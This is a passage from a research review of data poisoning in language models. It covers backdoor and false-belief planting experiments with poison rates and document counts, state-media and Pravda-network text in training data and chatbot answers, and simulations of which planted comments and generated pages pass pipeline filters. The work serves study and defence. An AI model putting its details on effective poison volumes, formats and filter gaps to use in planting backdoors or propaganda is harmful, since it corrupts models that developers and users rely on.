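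| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

The base models were easy to influence. Even at the lowest rate, the largest one shifted by 11 points. Tuning removed most of the effect at the highest rate, where the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shifts of one to three points could be noise, since the test used only 20 unseen answers for each pair of companies.

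These figures come from texts formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily detect. Text without the user and assistant labels shifted the base models almost as much, but after tuning it had practically no effect on the two largest models.

Graf and colleagues designed the experiment around the share of planted text, but their base-model results also fit the number of planted tokens well. The larger models were trained on more text, so the same share gave them more planted tokens. In each of two pairs of runs, the number of planted tokens was nearly the same even though the shares differed by a factor of ten.

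| Planted tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift in base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

This somewhat supports counting documents even when the target is an opinion. The comparison has the same weakness as Souly and colleagues' main one, because the model trained on more clean text was also larger. The match also disappeared after tuning, when the smaller model in both pairs kept considerably more of the effect.

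### What survives post-training

Hu and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether a planted behaviour survives post-training. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Planted documents taught the models to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer, using three stages of clean post-training: finetuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks.

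At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived all three stages and was stronger in larger models. The team tested two triggers, a common type of file path and a rare string of characters. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once.

| Parameters | Everyday trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
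| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The generous scoring overstates the risk in any single attempt, but models trained without planted text never ran the command. The most effective documents stated the rule as fact in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated an agent's conversations were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the everyday trigger in the largest model. As in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, documents that assert something can affect what a model later does in quite different settings.

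When Hu and colleagues cut the poison rate for the rare trigger to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts. At a rate twenty times higher (0.01%), the figure was 0.8%, but with one run at each rate, the exact values mean little. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed to reliably plant a backdoor in a base model. An amount of poison that works on a base model may therefore have almost no effect on the finished product, though running a specific command is also harder to learn than producing gibberish.

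Larger models kept more of the planted behaviour in this experiment but less of it in Graf and colleagues' experiment. This may be because post-training covered comparisons between companies but not the trigger. Learning to answer questions like an assistant could overwrite a crude preference for Boeing while leaving a rule about a trigger intact. Neither team tested this. If this explanation is right, planted claims would survive best on subjects that post-training rarely covers, which would include most local politics and recent events.

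Checking a model before post-training can also miss a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor was weak in the base models and emerged only when finetuning taught them the format of an agent's conversations.

### What the solvable theory describes

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, use the share of planted text as their unit, but they ask a different question. They want to know how much planted text damages a model's ability to predict ordinary, clean text. They compared models trained with and without planted text and found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

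increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poison rate)^a

The exponent *a* measures how quickly the damage grows as the poison rate rises. Doubling the rate doubles the damage if *a* is 1 and quadruples it if *a* is 2. *a* does not measure the chance that a trigger works or that a model repeats a planted claim.

Standard smooth models of learning predict an exponent of 2. Training on clean text brings a model to a minimum of the error, where a small change in any direction barely increases it. A little planted text moves the model away from that minimum by a distance proportional to the poison rate, and the error grows with the square of that distance. The exponents in the experiments were not whole numbers, so some part of this explanation had to be wrong.

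Halder and colleagues show how fractional exponents can arise in a simplified learner, a kind of linear regression that limits how much any one example can influence it. Much of the useful information in its data comes from rare, extreme examples, so a looser limit preserves more of that information but also gives planted examples more influence. The best limit depends on the poison rate, and this dependence produces the fractional exponent.

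The exponent changes with the amount of clean data available for each thing the learner has to estimate. If *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rare, the two cases are:

- thin clean data: a = q ÷ (q + 2)
- ample clean data: a = 2 − 2 ÷ q

For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 where clean data is thin and 1 where it is ample. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 would then reduce the damage by a factor of only 10 with thin data, but by a factor of 100 with ample data. This is because one planted example can outweigh the few clean examples that bear on the same quantity when data is thin, while ample clean data dilutes it everywhere.

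The language-model experiments behind the theory used models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on C4. The planted text was gibberish or a switch into French after a trigger. The researchers used higher poison rates than most attack studies to measure general damage. The fitted exponent changed with model size and during training, and the link between the regression and real language models rests on unproven assumptions. The theory therefore can't settle whether 250 documents are enough in a much larger training run.

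### From percentages to passages

A worked example shows how much the choice of unit matters. It applies Graf and colleagues' lowest poison rate, 0.001%, to their largest run, which used 52 billion tokens, and to a run of 15 trillion tokens, the figure Wei and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3. The planted questions and answers averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens at four tokens for every three words.

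| | 52 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% of the run | 520,000 tokens | 150 million tokens |
| The same amount in short passages | 10,400 | 3 million |
| 250 documents of 1,680 tokens | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| Their share of the run | 0.0008% | 0.0000028% |

The two units give nearly the same amount of text in the smaller run, but in the larger run the amounts differ by a factor of about 360.

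The calculation assumes that the model reads each passage once and that all the passages survive filtering. Graf and colleagues' estimate for planted comments suggests that very few would survive. The calculation also assumes that a given rate has the same effect in a run almost 300 times as large as the one in which it was tested. That is the weakest assumption, and the base-model results above suggest that the rate needed may fall as runs grow. The 10,400 passages are also not equivalent to 10,400 different documents, because Graf and colleagues repeated each of their 40 texts about 260 times.

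Planting a false belief seems to take more documents than planting a trigger. In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues report that false beliefs typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens, and that less plausible claims needed more. This is 8 to 40 times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues used. Pretraining would probably require even more, because Slocum and colleagues used a finetuning mixture with a high concentration of planted documents.

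The cost of writing the text is a minor obstacle on either view. At the price Slocum and colleagues paid, 150 million tokens would cost about $600. Getting three million passages published, crawled and past the filters would be much harder than getting a few thousand documents through, and would give investigators far more to find.

### Subjects with little competing text

A rare subject probably needs less planted text, because the planted passages make up a larger share of the text on that subject. Suppose a campaign gets 3,000 passages into the training data. They make up 0.1% of the text on their subject if the data already contains 3 million passages about it, but 75% if it contains only 1,000. The poison rate for the whole dataset is the same in both cases, so it may be the wrong share to measure.

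The evidence for this is indirect. Churina and colleagues' results fit the idea, but they cover only famous facts and were obtained without ordinary web text. Slocum and colleagues easily planted claims about recent events, but those claims were often plausible to begin with. Halder and colleagues' result for the case with little data is also consistent with the idea, but the quantities in their regression are not subjects that people write about.

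*Hubble* offers one partial test. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books, expecting the models to memorise the popular ones better because the web discusses them more. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger one memorised the popular ones only slightly better. Other text about a subject did not make a passage harder to memorise. But the rest of the web does not contradict a passage from a novel, so this is weak evidence about a false claim that competes with true ones.

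Graf and colleagues suggest that attackers could more easily saturate languages that have little text online, but did not test this. None of these experiments compared the effects of planting equal amounts of text about well-covered and barely covered subjects in one pretraining run.

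## Audits of real training data and deployed chatbots

A government that controls its country's press can plant text on a larger scale than any laboratory can. China's government has coordinated news coverage for years, and much of that coverage is free to read and easy to crawl. Waight and colleagues used it to test whether coordinated text has reached real training data and whether it affects commercial models' answers. Their paper reports six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries.

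The studies looked for two kinds of *state-coordinated media*. The first was about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that followed scripts from the central government. The second was about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. Almost all the scripted articles are older than ChatGPT, so people wrote them, and the studies are evidence about coordination and volume but only indirectly about machine writing.

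### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX and matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of its Chinese-language part. They scored the overlap in five-word runs between two documents from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Copied text can score low because adverts and other clutter on web pages dilute the overlap. Two research assistants read pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

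The overall rate doesn't show how concentrated the matches are. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions matched, depending on the keyword. The same method matched only 0.13% of the documents to Chinese Wikipedia. The shares by subject probably predict what a model will say about the Communist Party better than the overall rate does.

Only about 12% of the matched pages had the address of a known government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most pages contained passages of official wording among other content and were not reprints. Waight and colleagues think the matches occur mainly because stock official phrases spread across the Chinese internet, and to a lesser extent because crawlers visited newspapers that had to print the scripts. A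 blocklist of state outlets would miss most of this material. The 1.64% also includes pages that only borrow official language, and the owners of those pages may have had no part in any plan.

CulturaX is open to inspection, but commercial developers keep their training data secret, so in their second study Waight and colleagues looked for signs that commercial models had memorised state media. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state media, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced something close to the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

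Many of these phrases are slogans, such as a pledge to follow Xi Jinping Thought and strengthen the "Four Confidences". A model could learn such a slogan from a school essay or a critic's quotation as easily as from a scripted article. Waight and colleagues also tested the models on three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripts that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these passages, which is better evidence that they trained on the articles themselves.

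### Whether state media changes a model's answers

Only the third study trained a model, so it is the only direct test of whether this text changes one. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
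- ordinary documents from CulturaX

They then finetuned every version on the same English instructions and asked each one 144 political questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version with no extra pretraining.

After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. All three sets moved the answers in that direction, so part of the shift may come from training on any Chinese text. But scripted news had the strongest effect, and since the unscripted articles covered similar events, the extra effect probably comes from how the scripts describe them. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy and not an autocracy, while the version trained on CulturaX still answered that it was an autocracy.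 The effect also appeared in answers to questions in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing overlaps with simplified Chinese.

The slant remained after finetuning, unlike most of the preference for Boeing or Pfizer that Graf and colleagues planted. However, the finetuning was brief and in English, so it may not have changed the model's Chinese answers much.

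The conditions also strongly favoured the planted text. Llama 2's original training data contained very little Chinese to counteract the new articles, and the model was trained on them last, when text tends to have the most influence. The additional training data up to that point consisted entirely of the 6,400 articles, so that number doesn't indicate how many a campaign would need to get into a web-scale dataset. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they say it shows only a plausible mechanism, because they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

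The fourth and fifth studies looked for the same effect in commercial models. If those models learned from Chinese state media, their answers should reflect it more when a question is asked in Chinese than when it is asked in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into one language to hide which prompt language had produced each answer. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China, and 53% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects.

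When a language model judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models. The judge rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 73% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o, and 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These two experiments varied the language of the question, not the training data. They show that asking in Chinese causes a more favourable answer about China, but they can't show that state media is the reason, since people writing in Chinese may simply write more favourably about China than people writing in English.

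The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that one state's media could plausibly dominate the text in that language. When a country's press was less free, four commercial models tended to describe its government more favourably in the national language than in English. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked the models about the United States or China in the same languages, which is evidence against a general tendency to be positive in those languages. However, the study is correlational, and countries with less press freedom differ from others in many ways.

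Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, but that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. That seems fair, though media control includes censorship as well as publishing. A state can remove critical text at home that would compete with its own, while a foreign campaign can only add pages. The Chinese case may therefore overstate how much the same volume of text from a foreign campaign could change a model's answers about, say, French politics.

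For comparison, a developer can influence a model directly. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of prompts.

The commercial models in the main studies are now old, and some date from 2023. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation, language and cross-country tests with models that were current at publication and posted the results on the paper's companion site.

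### Foreign campaigns in Common Crawl

State media is an unusually large target. In April 2026, DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, published its search of Common Crawl for smaller operations aimed at foreign readers. To test whether a model had memorised any of their text, DFRLab also gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. It used a base model, which is less likely than an assistant to refuse to recite documents.

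| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network's English site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable |
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's RRN site | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge news sites | Many pages, no article text in those checked | No |
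| Press releases linked to Glassbridge | Pages with full text | Some, almost word for word |

Pravda's growth is the most striking result, but nobody knows yet how it has affected any model. Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles and before Common Crawl had archived more than a few of them. DFRLab chose the model because developers rarely release base models of that size. Olmo 3 is more recent, but its web text stops in December 2024, only a month after the count of 37. DFRLab forecasts that the material will "almost certainly skew" future answers on Russian foreign policy.

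If all 40,000 Pravda pages were in one snapshot of two billion, they would make up about one page in 50,000. At Olmo 3's overall survival rate of one document in eighty, around 500 of them would reach a training mix, and fewer if many are copies. DFRLab cites the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, but those were all used to train in one hidden trigger, and Pravda's pages are about thousands of different events.

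The recall test is better at showing that a text was in a model's training data than that it was absent. A model that continues a specific article nearly word for word was almost certainly trained on that text, although the copy may not have come from Common Crawl. But a model can also be trained on an article without memorising it. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that one 6-billion-parameter model could reproduce only about 1% of its training data. The result for Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for imitating real news outlets, is therefore weak evidence that Meta's filters kept its articles out. A model's ability to complete an RT article from its first sentence also doesn't show what it would tell someone who simply asks about biolabs.

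Common Crawl failed to capture the articles of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Glassbridge's sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in a reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves the raw page without running that code. The same firms' press releases were ordinary pages, and Llama 3.1 could reproduce one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War, along with some of the firms' phone numbers. Pravda's English site, by contrast, has a sitemap that lists its pages for crawlers. At least in these cases, web design affected what got into the training data as much as any filter did.

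### Who runs the Pravda network, and what it publishes

The network has been online since April 2022. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and named its administrator as TigerWeb, a company based in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard counted 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year, the figure usually cited. It extrapolated from a sample of sites that published about 20,000 articles every two days, which excluded some of the network's busiest sites.

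Very little of what the Pravda network publishes is original. According to NewsGuard, it republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. DFRLab reports that the network uses AI tools, and publishing at that rate in so many languages would be hard without machine translation. But neither organization measured how much of the text was written by a language model, machine-translated or copied, so Pravda, though clearly coordinated, is an uncertain example of machine-written text.

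OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a Russian network that uses its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 to write fake news for hundreds of sites. This is a better example of machine-written text than Pravda. A deduplication filter can remove articles that Pravda has copied within one language, but not translations or newly written articles.

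The evidence that Pravda exists to influence AI models is circumstantial, though many accounts treat the claim as settled. Hardly anyone reads the sites. NewsGuard puts the main English one at 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels average 43 followers. Yet the network publishes constantly and works to rank high in search results. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

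All of this is consistent with a plan to reach AI models, but most of it also fits a contractor whose client pays for volume and never checks the readership. Sitemaps and search optimisation are ordinary publishing tools. Dougan runs his own fake news sites, and Pravda has spread some of his stories, but NewsGuard doesn't show that he speaks for Pravda.

Leaked files provide much more direct evidence about another operator, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions. Baker and Bengani (2026) describe 73 of the firm's files in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*. One plan for Germany listed 200,000 web pages as already created and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. European officials and researchers told the reporters they believed the files were genuine, and internet records confirmed that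 42 websites in the firm's screenshots existed.

DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) attributes Doppelgänger to this firm. Llama 3.1 could not recite Doppelgänger's pages, but those pages date from 2023 and the German plan from January 2026, so the failed recall cannot show whether the plan worked. The leak does show that at least one Russian contractor sells influence over chatbots as a service, with monthly targets.

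Some model developers have acted without waiting for proof of harm. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual open model, describes removing sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the pretraining data. The model's developers knew of no earlier model that had filtered for Russian state propaganda. They justify the step by citing the network's volume and NewsGuard's tests of chatbots.

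### The dispute over chatbots' answers

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda had spread. It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt from a user trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48%, and did neither in 18%. For example, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons when asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

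The headline figure was taken as evidence that Pravda had "infected" AI models, but the test can't support that conclusion. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers in total linked to Pravda, and some of those debunked the claim. At least 95 of the false answers therefore did not link to the network, though two of the ten chatbots never give sources. Russian state media and other operations also spread the claims, so a chatbot could have picked them up elsewhere. NewsGuard had found a nearly identical rate, 32%, in July 2024, using stories linked to Dougan.

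In October 2025 the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* published a direct challenge, *LLMs grooming or data voids*. The study tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern on each chatbot. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Four answers (1%) used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

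They attribute the exceptions to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic retrieves whatever is available. All 34 references to Pravda came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Five of the 13 prompts were NewsGuard's and produced 14 of the references. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none.

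The gap between 34% and 5% is partly due to differences in how the audits were designed. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from a user seeking misinformation, some with instructions meant to get round a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with a warning attached, while the Harvard audit counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The Harvard researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts, but their own sample is small. Each prompt accounts for 32 of the 416 answers, so swapping two or three prompts could change the result substantially. They call their study preliminary and could not rule out that some chatbots had simply made things up.

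The larger difficulty is that a data void and deliberate manipulation can both be at work. An operator who wants to influence a chatbot would do best to publish on topics nobody else has covered, and the Harvard researchers acknowledge that someone can create a void on purpose. They argue that successful "grooming", or planting text for models to learn from, would produce references to Pravda across all kinds of prompts. But in the training experiments, the model learned planted claims most easily when they concerned recent events it had little information about, which suggests that a successful campaign would also show up mainly on obscure questions. The audit is good evidence that Pravda has not changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects, but it can't show whether anyone deliberately exploited the voids.

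### Newer audits

Three audits from 2026 help separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the chatbot. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran and asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the claims. They left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, which sometimes returned a first page with nothing relevant except the falsehood. The test included no prompts from a user seeking misinformation, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked every claim.

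*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that studies online disinformation, did the opposite and built its questions from topics that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered. GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot attributed it or cast doubt on it. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third of all its answers (48% of those that repeated it) and Claude in about a fifth (28%). Asked eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

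The think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a news report on the audit, about one in six of the 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories, but objects that this doesn't show that Russia built the websites to mislead AI.

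| Audit | What the prompts covered | Answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda, some with malicious prompts | 450 from 10 chatbots | 34% repeated the claim |
| Harvard, April 2025 | Pravda's claims, both broad and obscure | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | Fact-checked claims from three states | 180 from 6 chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk it |
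| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 from 5 models | 17% supported or amplified it |
| GDI, 2026 | Topics with no mainstream coverage | 256 from 2 models | About 70% repeated it, often with attribution |

The dates for the Harvard and NPR audits are when the researchers collected the answers. The audits define their outcomes differently, so the results don't form a trend. Even so, the highest rate comes from the audit that chose topics with no reliable coverage, which fits the data-void explanation. Audits that only count citations are less informative, because a chatbot may cite a state outlet in order to contradict it. One such audit, by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026).

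### What chatbot audits can show about training

Most of the documented cases point to live search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and the audit came out on 6 March, too soon for any company to have trained and released a model on the article. GDI's question about Volnoye concerned an announcement from July 2026, and both chatbots answered with reports they found online. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, says that this kind of manipulation works on the live web without changing the model.

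The Common Crawl figures make it even less likely that training on Pravda's English pages affected the 2025 audits. The archive held 37 of those pages in November 2024, and the chatbots that NewsGuard tested a few months later had presumably finished most of their training by then. However, companies also run their own crawlers, and RT and other outlets carried the same stories, so the training data may have contained the claims even without Pravda's pages.

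To detect an effect of training, an auditor would have to switch off web search and ask about claims old enough to be in the training data. With search on, the results could lead a chatbot to refute a claim it would otherwise have accepted, or to repeat one it would otherwise have rejected. It would be even better to compare the model with an earlier version trained before the pages appeared. None of the five audits reports such a comparison.

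GDI gave Claude a list of 191 suspect sites to exclude. The number of answers whose search results included a listed site fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the model may have been inclined to accept them anyway. The sample is too small to tell, but the result suggests that blocking a source may not stop a chatbot from agreeing with its claims.

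NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models may do much better on such questions when fact-checking articles enter their training data. This may be consistent with the seemingly conflicting work of Mayne and colleagues on documents that deny a claim, because belief fell in their experiments when documents gave the true answer, as a good fact-check usually does. If fact-checks do help in training, a reliable article about an obscure event could be useful both when a chatbot searches for it and later when a new model trains on it.

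## Simulations of the data pipeline: what current filters let through

Developers discard most of Common Crawl, so a page in the archive may never be used to train a model. HalfLife, a method from Graf and colleagues, uses simulation to estimate the chance that text planted on a random web page ends up in a finished dataset. Planting text on real websites and tracking it would be the surest test, but it would mean spamming those sites and might contaminate other people's models.

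### From a comment to a dataset

The simulation used comments, because many sites let strangers add text to their pages. HalfLife multiplies three probabilities, each of which applies only to pages that passed the step before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They also took saved pages, replaced the real comments with short planted ones, and extracted the text with the tool that Olmo 3's developers used. The extracted text still contained the planted comment 71.9% of the time. They then ran the pages through Olmo 3's published filters, and 5.5% survived.

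0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The 5.5% combines three filters, which the table separates. It follows a million random pages through the whole process.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
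| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Most losses have little to do with the planted text. The great majority of pages drop out because they have no comments, and the language filter removes pages that aren't in English. A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of getting into the dataset, or closer to 10% if the page is in English and the other rates stay the same.

The overall estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. In the researchers' breakdown of comment platforms, only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%. Many sites also moderate comments or block bots, which a saved page doesn't reveal. The researchers tested posting only on websites they set up on their own machines, and they tested one open pipeline, which may differ from those of commercial developers.

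HalfLife also leaves out campaigns that run their own websites. These campaigns don't need other sites' comment sections, but their pages have to pass the filters without somebody else's article on the page.

### What the filters respond to

Pages with planted comments survived filtering 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their natural comments. Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. The filters score whole pages, and a comment of under 40 words is usually a small part of one, so whether the comment gets through depends mostly on the text around it.

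This probably explains why, in the same study, survival did not significantly improve when GPT-4.1 revised planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters. Revision was hardly needed, since one comment that got through the filters asserted that gravity does not exist in Australia.

Deduplication made no difference to survival either, but the simulation was a weak test of it because the team compared only a small sample of pages from one snapshot, whereas a full pipeline compares pages across many snapshots. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It traced the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. One home-made tarpit reused a small pool of pages under many addresses. Common Crawl captured it 179 times in the first half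 of 2026, but those captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Another tarpit, Nepenthes, writes new text for each address, and 511 captures yielded 495 distinct documents. Deduplication would therefore remove most of the first tarpit's output but almost none of Nepenthes's.

Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Like Glassbridge's articles, adverts usually load only when a browser runs the page's code, so Common Crawl misses them. When the team opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared, but inside sealed frames that text extraction can't read. The little text outside the frames came from Google or from stray code. The way web adverts are delivered therefore makes them a poor route into training data, even without filtering.

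### Whole pages of generated text

Zhang and colleagues' experiments are closer to the case of a campaign with its own pages. They collected 968 text documents from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers automatically generated text and code with deliberate errors. In one sports report, the Kansas City Royals play a team called the Fort Worth Astros. Three annotators checked 158 of the documents and found errors in 110.

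The researchers ran the texts through reproductions of the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines. DCLM is an open dataset with especially strict filtering. The researchers also ran unfiltered Common Crawl pages through the pipelines, along with genuine technical documentation, which Poison Fountain's output often resembles.

| Text | Survived FineWeb | Survived C4 | Survived DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
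| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

In the first two rows, faulty text survived two of the pipelines more often than real pages did, but only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. If nearly all the surviving pages were English, then English pages survived FineWeb's filters about 31% of the time and C4's about 54%. On that comparison, FineWeb removed the faulty text more often than ordinary English text, and C4 removed both at about the same rate.

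FineWeb's filters still didn't detect the errors. Most of the removals came from one rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, and it removed genuine documentation even more often. Zhang and colleagues also compared texts from three published poisoning attacks with their clean originals, and the survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

Asking a language model to check the content would not be an easy fix. The annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly on which documents were faulty (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the annotators much less, scoring 0.16 to 0.57.

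In the reproduced FineWeb pipeline, 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages survived filtering. Two of the snapshots used to build the real FineWeb contained 36 Nepenthes pages, so at that rate about one should have got through. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those snapshots and found exactly one Nepenthes page. Its text is nonsense ("the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population"), but the language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page is too few to confirm the rate, but it shows that generated junk has reached a real training dataset.

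### Whether quality classifiers prefer machine writing

Rule-based filters mostly count things, while quality classifiers are meant to make finer judgements. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a study of quality classifiers, shows that a page's score measures only how closely it resembles the classifier's good examples. The classifier doesn't compare the page with others in the dataset, so a thousand competent articles that repeat the same invented statistic could all score well.

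The good examples often include machine-written text, as they did for Olmo 3. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a French and English model, DCLM's classifier learned from synthetic instructions and from popular explanations on Reddit. *GneissWeb* (2025), another web dataset, used that classifier along with its own, trained partly on synthetic data. *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists textbook-style material written by language models among its good examples.

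These classifiers may well therefore favour fluent machine prose. DCLM's classifier on its own passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages, so DCLM's other filters kept most of the faulty text out. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates educational value from 0 to 5, gave Poison Fountain's text an average of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 for pages from FineWeb. But Poison Fountain mostly imitates technical documentation, so its genre could account for both results.

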